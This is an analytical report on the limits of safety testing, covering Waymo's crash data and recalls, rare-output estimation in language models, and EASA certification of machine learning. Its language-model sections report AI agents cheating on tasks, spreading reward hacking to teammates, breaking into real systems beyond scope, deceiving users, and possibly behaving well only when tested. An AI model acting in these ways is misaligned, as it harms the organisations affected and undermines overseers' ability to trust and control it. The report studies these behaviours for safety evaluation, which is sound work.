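| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even in the last row, which has only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if the human figure is accurate.

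The latest peer-reviewed comparison, published by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo in 2025, covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. Its main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar difference in insurance data. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars.

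Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the crash reports of driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but the rate in Austin was 4% higher. The Austin sample was small. Nobody could make the same comparison for other companies, because they do not publish their mileage.

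### Outcomes that remain uncertain

These records are now sufficient to compare automated vehicles with human drivers on crashes with injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries on city streets, but not on deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would still have a 5% chance of having none. A single death would raise the distance needed to show that the fleet matches the human rate to about 435 million miles. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately and includes them with serious injuries. The IIHS study covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found no fatal crash, but this supports only an upper limit of six per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

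The totals also obscure gaps in the evidence. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but a difference that small could be due to chance. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious crash in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and includes hardly any driving in snow.

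### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and wait for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove past. Waymo explains why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the feature could treat a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as an obstruction and move it on while the bus's lights were still flashing, which the feature had not done before.

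Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and identified the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for a bus. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

This failure required few conditions to coincide, which fits the interaction rule from the bug reports. But one of them was the new prediction method, so no amount of testing on the previous release could have revealed it. The failure was also not especially rare. According to NHTSA, Waymo drove about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles during the seven weeks when the citations occurred. At that rate, 3.5 million miles of representative driving with the new software would have had a 95% chance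 of including at least one such event, and the whole fleet drove that far in less than two weeks.

The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus in clear weather and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A tester who covered every combination of weather, light and traffic would still miss this failure unless the test parameters also included a mistaken human answer.

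In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after the update. The agency has not yet established their causes, which may include the original fault, remote assistance or something else.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the combination of flooding and a faster road might lead the cars to slow but not stop.

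Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. The company had passed 200 million miles two months before the incident, so even that much driving had not led it to correct the behaviour. San Antonio is not among the five areas in its published crash comparison.

Waymo responded on the same day by using weather rules and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, in effect shrinking the ODD. Such restrictions can keep cars out of a dangerous combination of conditions before engineers know how to handle it, provided the conditions are detected in time. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

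Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five that did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

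The statistical evidence from mileage assumes that runs are independent, so these clusters weaken it. Every car uses nearly the same software, so when one misreads a construction site, the next may do the same.

Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it nevertheless recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles. Again, there were no known collisions or injuries from these incidents.

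### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had warned years earlier against relying on mileage. In *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) argue that roads, weather, lighting and behaviour combine in too many ways for road tests to cover, even within a restricted operational design domain (ODD). They estimate that each build of hardware and software would need billions of varied miles to show human-level safety. Like Littlewood, they restart the count of miles after every repair.

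Waymo's totals combine miles from many releases. The company says that dividing the miles by release would leave too little data for each, and that researchers routinely group different versions when they study safety technology. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but it does not show that the next release will do as well. For that, Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release.

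The rarer the outcome, the more miles it takes to show that a software release is as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that a release matches them. The fleet drives that far in about four weeks. Showing that one unchanged version matches the human fatality rate would take about a year and a half, even if nobody died. The software with the school-bus fault was in wide use for only about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it.

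Koopman also objects that results from one set of cities do not establish safety in others with different conditions. The flood in San Antonio supports this objection, since years of driving in dry places provide little information about deep water. He argues that deaths are too rare for the present mileage to support conclusions about them, and the company agrees.

### Deployment without complete coverage

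Supporters of deployment reply that a car can reduce harm even if some combinations of conditions are still dangerous for it. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waiting until engineers had found every failure would have meant accepting those crashes. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that cars in wide use would collect experience and improve faster. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people had expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

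This is a good argument for allowing the service where it has been measured, but an average can stay low despite a serious unknown fault. If a new failure caused one serious crash every 10 million miles, Waymo's rate would rise from about 0.01 to 0.11 per million miles, still roughly half the human rate, but the fault would cause 27 serious crashes over 271 million miles. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its safety chief could truthfully cite 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

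People who accept the average as a reason to deploy can still disagree about such a fault. It may endanger particular people, such as children getting off a bus, while road users in general benefit.

Field records reveal failures that engineers can turn into tests, including failures that depend on conditions missing from the parameter list. But to show that no dangerous combination remained, the fleet would have to encounter every combination. At Waymo's 3.5 million miles a week, a combination that occurs once in a billion miles would take five and a half years to appear on average. By then, Waymo would have changed the software many times, and the first encounter might be the accident that the evidence was supposed to prevent. Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and it searches for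 others in simulation.

Regulators are beginning to write requirements based on these incidents. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests could reveal, before a car enters service, that it drives past school buses. They would not help with situations that the fleet had not encountered and regulators had not imagined.

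## Sampling the behaviour of language models

A language model takes text as input, and text has no agreed list of parameters, whereas engineers testing a driverless car can name speed, rainfall and road type. Prompts differ in topic, language, tone and length, but also in a single misspelt word or an instruction given three messages earlier. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser, every file and web page it opens also becomes part of the input.

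### Prompts as a parameter space

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The small research models in Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The number of possible prompts is 48,262 raised to the power of the prompt's length:

| Tokens in the prompt | Possible prompts | Time to run them all at 1,000 per second |
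|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 billion | 27 days |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3,600 years |
| 20 | 4.7 × 10<sup>93</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>83</sup> years |

Nearly all possible 20-token prompts are gibberish that no user would type. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> sensible prompts, as many as the cells in a grid of twenty parameters with ten intervals each. Twenty tokens is about one sentence, and people also give models whole documents.

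Dividing inputs into cells does not help much with language models. An interval of rainfall groups physically close values, but tokens have no such order and cannot be divided into intervals. A developer can instead sort prompts by subject or purpose, but nothing determines how fine the categories should be, and two prompts in the same category may differ only by the word "not", which can reverse the meaning. A claim that tests covered every category therefore depends mostly on how the developer chose the categories.

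The operational profile is also unstable because people change their prompts in response to the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put it to new uses as its capabilities grow. Even a representative sample of last month's queries can therefore be a poor guide to next month's.

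A language model usually chooses each token of its answer at random, according to probabilities that it calculates. It can therefore pass a test once and fail it the next time on the same prompt, so even trying every prompt once would not cover all of its possible behaviour.

### Ten thousand tests and a billion queries

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer with a probability of one in ten million per query. The answer has about a 0.1% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 test queries, but would appear about 100 times on average in a billion user queries. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

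If a language model gives a harmful answer to one query in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer once. If 10,000 test queries produce no harmful answers, the tester can conclude from the zero-failure bound, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. That rate would allow up to 300,000 harmful answers in a billion queries. The bound also assumes that the test queries represent real use.

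### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A test that records only pass or fail does not show how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer. Two queries may both pass even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a trillion. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast how the model will respond to many more.

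Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It roughly indicates how bad the worst of *n* queries will be. The forecast assumes that

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>,

where *C* and *k* are positive constants estimated from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. For example, suppose *Q* is one in a million for *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 for *n* = 1,000. The exponent of ten has fallen from 6 to 4, by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in *n*, *Q* is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000. A tester who had collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

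Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. In a second experiment, they generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant and measured how often each led a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, not just to the highest ones. The table gives the average error on a logarithmic scale, converted to the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low:

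| Quantity forecast | Extrapolating from the ten highest values | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

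For the first quantity, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so an average error of 50 means some of the others were very far off. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one harmful text, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

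The method depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution but acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where it holds. Measurements alone cannot confirm this assumption, just as they cannot confirm the limit on how steeply a safety margin can fall.

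Suppose one query in 50,000 is very different from the rest, perhaps because it is written in a rare file format, and almost always produces the harmful answer. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of containing at least one such query. If it contains none, the ten highest values all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast describes only those. In use, 100,000 queries have an 86% chance of including at least one of the dangerous ones.

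Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift between test queries and later ones. Their larger query sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking it would take millions to billions of queries.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

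The forecasts start from queries whose elicitation probabilities are small but measurable. Wu and Hilton had earlier studied how to estimate the probability of an output so rare that a limited number of runs would almost certainly not produce it. They used three models with one, two and four layers, tiny by present standards, and eight artificial ways of generating prompts, such as drawing random English words. The rare event was that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token.

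Since the models were so small, Wu and Hilton could run each of them on 4.3 billion random prompts per type to find the true probabilities. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. (At the lower end the "true" values are themselves rough, because an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.)

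One group of methods used importance sampling to concentrate on prompts that make the target token likely. The other group used the models' internal activations. Just before one of these models outputs a token, its state is a list of 512 numbers. Wu and Hilton recorded this state for many prompts, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 records into more than four billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share that would lead to the target token.

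Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton gave a reason to continue with the second approach. A model might output a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code that nobody can trace back to the input. Finding a prompt that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. Someone who understands how the hash works can still estimate the probability by treating the codes as random, which gives about one in 10<sup>77</sup> for a 256-bit code.

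In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) later found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable prompt and gives an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining the internal states tends to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For instance, if two parts are never large at the same time, recombination creates states in which both are large, which no prompt could produce. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

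Parulekar and Liu instead applied a form of subset simulation to the internal states, approaching the rare output in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. For a safety claim, a method that overestimates may be preferable to a more accurate one, provided its bias is always in that direction, which nobody can check on a model too large for the true probabilities to be known.

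Wu and Hilton also call their single-token setting unrealistic, because the behaviour that worries developers, such as carrying out a harmful plan, may involve long stretches of text and many actions in the outside world.

### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

Published tests of agents usually report how often something happened in a fixed set of tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it is 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still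 using.

Differences this large are informative about the models. But a model could score 4% by cheating in 4% of runs in every scenario, or by always cheating in one scenario and never in the other 24. Repeating each scenario a thousand times would give a very precise 4% for both models, and would not show how the second behaves in a 26th scenario. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all the tasks that agents perform, finding one in which the model always cheats would be consistent with it doing so in anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of tasks. However, Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so this calculation doesn't apply to a particular company's tasks. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%.

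Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they do not end up in training data, but this makes it harder for a customer to judge how closely the scenarios resemble the work the agent will do.

Figures differ on other sets of tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models in that study attempted to cheat, with 475 runs per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The models differ between these studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tasks.

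An experiment that changes one condition at a time isolates the effect of that condition. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

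In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who ran each agent alone would never vary what its teammates had done. The result also undermines the assumption that runs are independent, so a thousand agents that can read each other's work may provide much less evidence than a thousand separate runs.

### Incident reports from 2026

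In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which their models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. For the most part, these reports do not support the conclusion that earlier tests had missed the behaviours.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the reports it publishes with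 new models, so testing had found them. The evaluators were wrong about the network connection, an operating parameter they believed they had held fixed.

In one evaluation, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, the behaviour has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs under the same conditions. Finding it therefore depended much more on testing under the right conditions than on running many tests.

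In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a cybersecurity test. The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates that there had been earlier evidence here too. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so their runs were not independent either.

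Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company observed these actions both in evaluations and in its own use of the models, so they are not clear examples of behaviour that testing had missed.

The reports document one definite gap, in a search of past records. Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. This search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and one of them contained the fourth break-in, which happened in January and came to light only in August. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed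 signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

### Monitoring and evidence from inside the model

Developers can reply that they do not need to cover every possible prompt if they check how the model responds to the prompts it actually receives. Monitoring requires neither a grid nor a forecast of how people will use the model. A monitor that catches only half of the 100 harmful answers in the earlier example will, on average, first detect one at the second occurrence.

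OpenAI added a monitor of this kind to a model that works on long tasks. The monitor reviews the whole session because a series of actions may be harmful even if each one looks innocent. It can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had pursued misaligned actions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions. These were known cases, so the detection rate for unfamiliar kinds of failure could be lower.

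How much a monitor lowers the limit established by testing depends on whether it catches behaviour the tests overlooked. Suppose 10,000 tests with no harmful answers support a limit of three harmful answers in 10,000, and a monitor misses 1% of harmful answers. If the 1% also applies to whatever the tests overlooked, at most three harmful answers in a million get through. But if the people who built the monitor failed to imagine the same behaviour as the people who wrote the tests, the monitor may miss nearly all of it, and the limit remains three in 10,000. Redundant versions of a program have the same weakness. False alarms are another problem, because a monitor that wrongly flags one query in 1,000 produces a million false alerts per billion queries.

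*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running catalogue, counts 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, including five that might have fooled a user who looked closely. It is fairly encouraging that no agent in the listed cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if someone had applied it. However, like the bug reports behind the interaction rule, the catalogue can include only incidents that people noticed, so it would omit any in which an agent successfully hid its actions.

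Monitoring can also improve the forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to predict how much longer a model can run at low risk. Because these data come from current use, a changing operational profile is less of a problem. If a harm is unacceptable even once, the monitor has to block the action before it takes effect.

Evidence about a model's internals is most useful where tests are least informative. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model might detect signs that it is being tested and behave well only then. Passing any number of tests would not rule this out. They propose defining a range of inputs broad enough to include everything the model might meet in use, and using the model's activations to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without having to find an input that triggers it. If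 this worked, it could strengthen a safety case as a proof or a simple design strengthens the prior for a conventional program. So far, researchers have tried these estimates on single tokens in models of up to four layers.

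## Certification documents: which coverage claims are asked for and accepted

Before an airline can use the runway camera, its makers have to convince an aviation authority that it is safe. The authority cannot require tests of every combination of conditions, so it has to accept weaker evidence. Authorities settled decades ago on what that evidence should be for ordinary aircraft software.

### Approval without a failure rate

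European and US rules for large aircraft set a target for the aircraft's systems of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers check a design against this target by combining the known failure rates of pumps, sensors and other parts. They leave software errors out of the calculation because software does not wear out and nobody can test it long enough to measure so low a rate.

Instead, authorities judge software by how its developers built and checked it. The usual standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Safety engineers first decide how bad the effect of a malfunction could be, and the answer determines the software's level:

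| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |

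Testers write tests from the software's requirements and then measure which code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function that nobody asked for.

The extra criterion for level A limits the number of combinations. Consider a program that gives a warning if an aircraft is low and is either fast or descending steeply. Its three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

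| Test | Low | Fast | Steep | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is low, tests 1 and 3 only in whether it is fast, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether it is descending steeply. Each condition has therefore changed the result by itself. A decision with twenty conditions typically needs about 21 tests, whereas testing all combinations would take about a million. Even for the most critical aviation software, regulators accept a coverage criterion that requires tests only in proportion to the number of conditions.

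Authorities approve level A software under DO-178C because they judge that the care required by its 71 objectives is enough. Reaching a level does not establish the software's failure rate, and a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> cannot be calculated from the objectives. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of the tests with formal proofs.

Engineers learn little about a neural network from code coverage. The program that runs the network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single image may execute nearly every statement. Its behaviour depends on the network's weights, and engineers cannot trace each weight to a requirement.

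### EASA's objectives for machine learning

In its Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA keeps ordinary software assurance for the program that runs a network and adds "learning assurance" for what the network has learned. It sets objectives and describes "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways in which an applicant might meet them. These objectives bear most directly on coverage:

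| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout data management | A review of completeness against the requirements and the ODD, statistical tests of representativeness, and independent training and test data |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate | Test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" |
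| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Statistical limits on how much worse the network does in use than in development |
| LM-12 | Verify that small input disturbances do not upset the network | Tests throughout the ODD, including edge and corner cases |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained network is complete | Performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters, and stability results that cover the whole ODD |

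In DM-07, EASA offers counting the data points in each hypercube as one example and sets neither a cell size nor a minimum number of points. It says applicants have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert work and judgement. The main difficulty, according to EASA, is getting reliable information about how the relevant phenomena are distributed in the ODD.

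It also suggests projecting the data onto two or three axes and looking for empty areas in the plot. Such a plot can hide a gap. If the data fill a cube except for a hollow in the middle, a flat projection still looks full because points in front of and behind the hollow cover it.

EASA suggests checking representativeness with standard statistical tests on parameters such as altitude or time of day. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can codify every possible background.

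### What a generalisation bound covers

A *generalisation bound* limits the gap between a network's error on the data used to develop it and its error on new data. EASA gives a classic example. With *n* training examples, the gap is below

√([*v* ln(2*n*/*v*) + ln(1/δ)] / *n*),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and *v* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex the family of models is. If *v* is one million, ten million training images limit the gap only to 55 percentage points. Limiting it to one point takes about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

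It also mentions bounds from a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. For a finished network tested on 10,000 independent images, a standard bound puts the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. Such bounds are much more practical, but they cover only the average error over all conditions. LM-04 therefore requires a kind of rarity claim, that failures are rare overall, and an applicant could satisfy it with a network that always fails in one rare cell of operating conditions.

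### "Whole ODD" or "necessary level"

Stefani and colleagues read EASA's guidance as demanding "proof that no critical gaps exist" within the ODD. The wording partly supports this reading, since DM-08, LM-12 and LM-16 all refer to the whole ODD. A developer who followed this reading literally would have to test every cell at the chosen resolution.

The rest of the text suggests a weaker requirement. DM-08 refers to a "necessary level" of completeness, a phrase that would be unnecessary if every cell had to be covered. Requiring proof would also leave little room for the expert judgement that EASA expects under DM-07. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) notes that EASA sets no concrete thresholds for representativeness and does not specify how to quantify completeness.

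The most specific criterion, in LM-16, calls for performance results on all pairs of ODD parameters. If this means all pairs of intervals from different parameters, it is coverage of strength two. For twenty parameters with ten intervals each, a covering array of 180 runs covers all 19,000 pairs and takes 0.18 seconds at 1,000 runs per second.

However, one run per pair is hardly enough to evaluate performance. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1% for every one of the 19,000 pairs takes about 1,300 runs of each pair without a failure. Since every run counts towards 190 pairs, about 130,000 runs could be enough if they are spread evenly across the pairs. An applicant could complete them in little more than two minutes, but the results could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

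EASA therefore does not ask for a completeness guarantee in the sense of this report. An applicant still cannot count on pairwise coverage being enough, because EASA can set further conditions for an individual project and can ask for more coverage where the "necessary level" has no number. On the other hand, Stefani and colleagues would let applicants leave out combinations of negligible probability if the authority agrees.

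EASA does not expect formal proof to provide the coverage that sampling and simulation cannot guarantee any time soon. It calls formal methods promising for checking robustness, but in the 2024 paper it describes them as limited to local evaluations. The VerticalCAS proof went beyond local evaluations to whole encounters, but the networks had only a few inputs.

### How two projects checked coverage

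EASA and Collins Aerospace tried such checks in a joint study, ForMuLA, on a network that predicts how long a part will remain usable. To assess completeness, they divided the ODD into subspaces and checked whether each held enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the demonstration covered only two categorical variables, mission pattern and operating environment, and the researchers judged the result by looking at a plot. They did not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

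ForMuLA assessed representativeness by comparing the durations of flight phases with the normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. It mainly used a chi-squared test, which compares the number of data points in each interval with the number expected. ForMuLA reported that the test could reject data that visually matched the target distribution, and that the test became unreliable when intervals had few or no expected points.

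With a chi-squared test, a harmless deviation that passes in a small data set can also fail in a large one, so an applicant who collects more data can be worse off. If the target is an even split between two intervals and the data split 50.5% to 49.5%, the statistic is 0.1 for 1,000 points and 100 for a million. The usual limit is 3.84, so only the smaller data set passes.

Stefani and colleagues therefore turned to other measures, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all intervals, where *P* is an interval's target share and *Q* is its share of the data. They propose calling a result below 0.05 "excellent". For an empty interval, they set *Q* to one in a million so that the sum stays finite.

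A test set can get this rating even if it omits a condition. If heavy rain makes up 0.5% of approaches and the test set has none, but everything else is in proportion, the divergence is about 0.038, which is in the "excellent" range.

Their method also checks one parameter at a time. Half of the approaches in a test set could have a low sun and a dry runway, and the other half a high sun and a wet runway. If half of real approaches have a low sun and half have a wet runway, both parameters match their real frequencies, yet the tests never combine a low sun with a wet runway. Stefani and colleagues leave such gaps to a separate completeness check that follows. But adding runs to fill the rare combinations makes the data less representative again. An applicant can avoid this by keeping two test sets, a representative one for estimating failure probability and another for covering combinations.

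The larger project was MLEAP, a two-year study for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. Its final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), identifies more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness and draws on more than 80 references. The researchers tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on aviation data, including tables for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, photographs of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic controllers.

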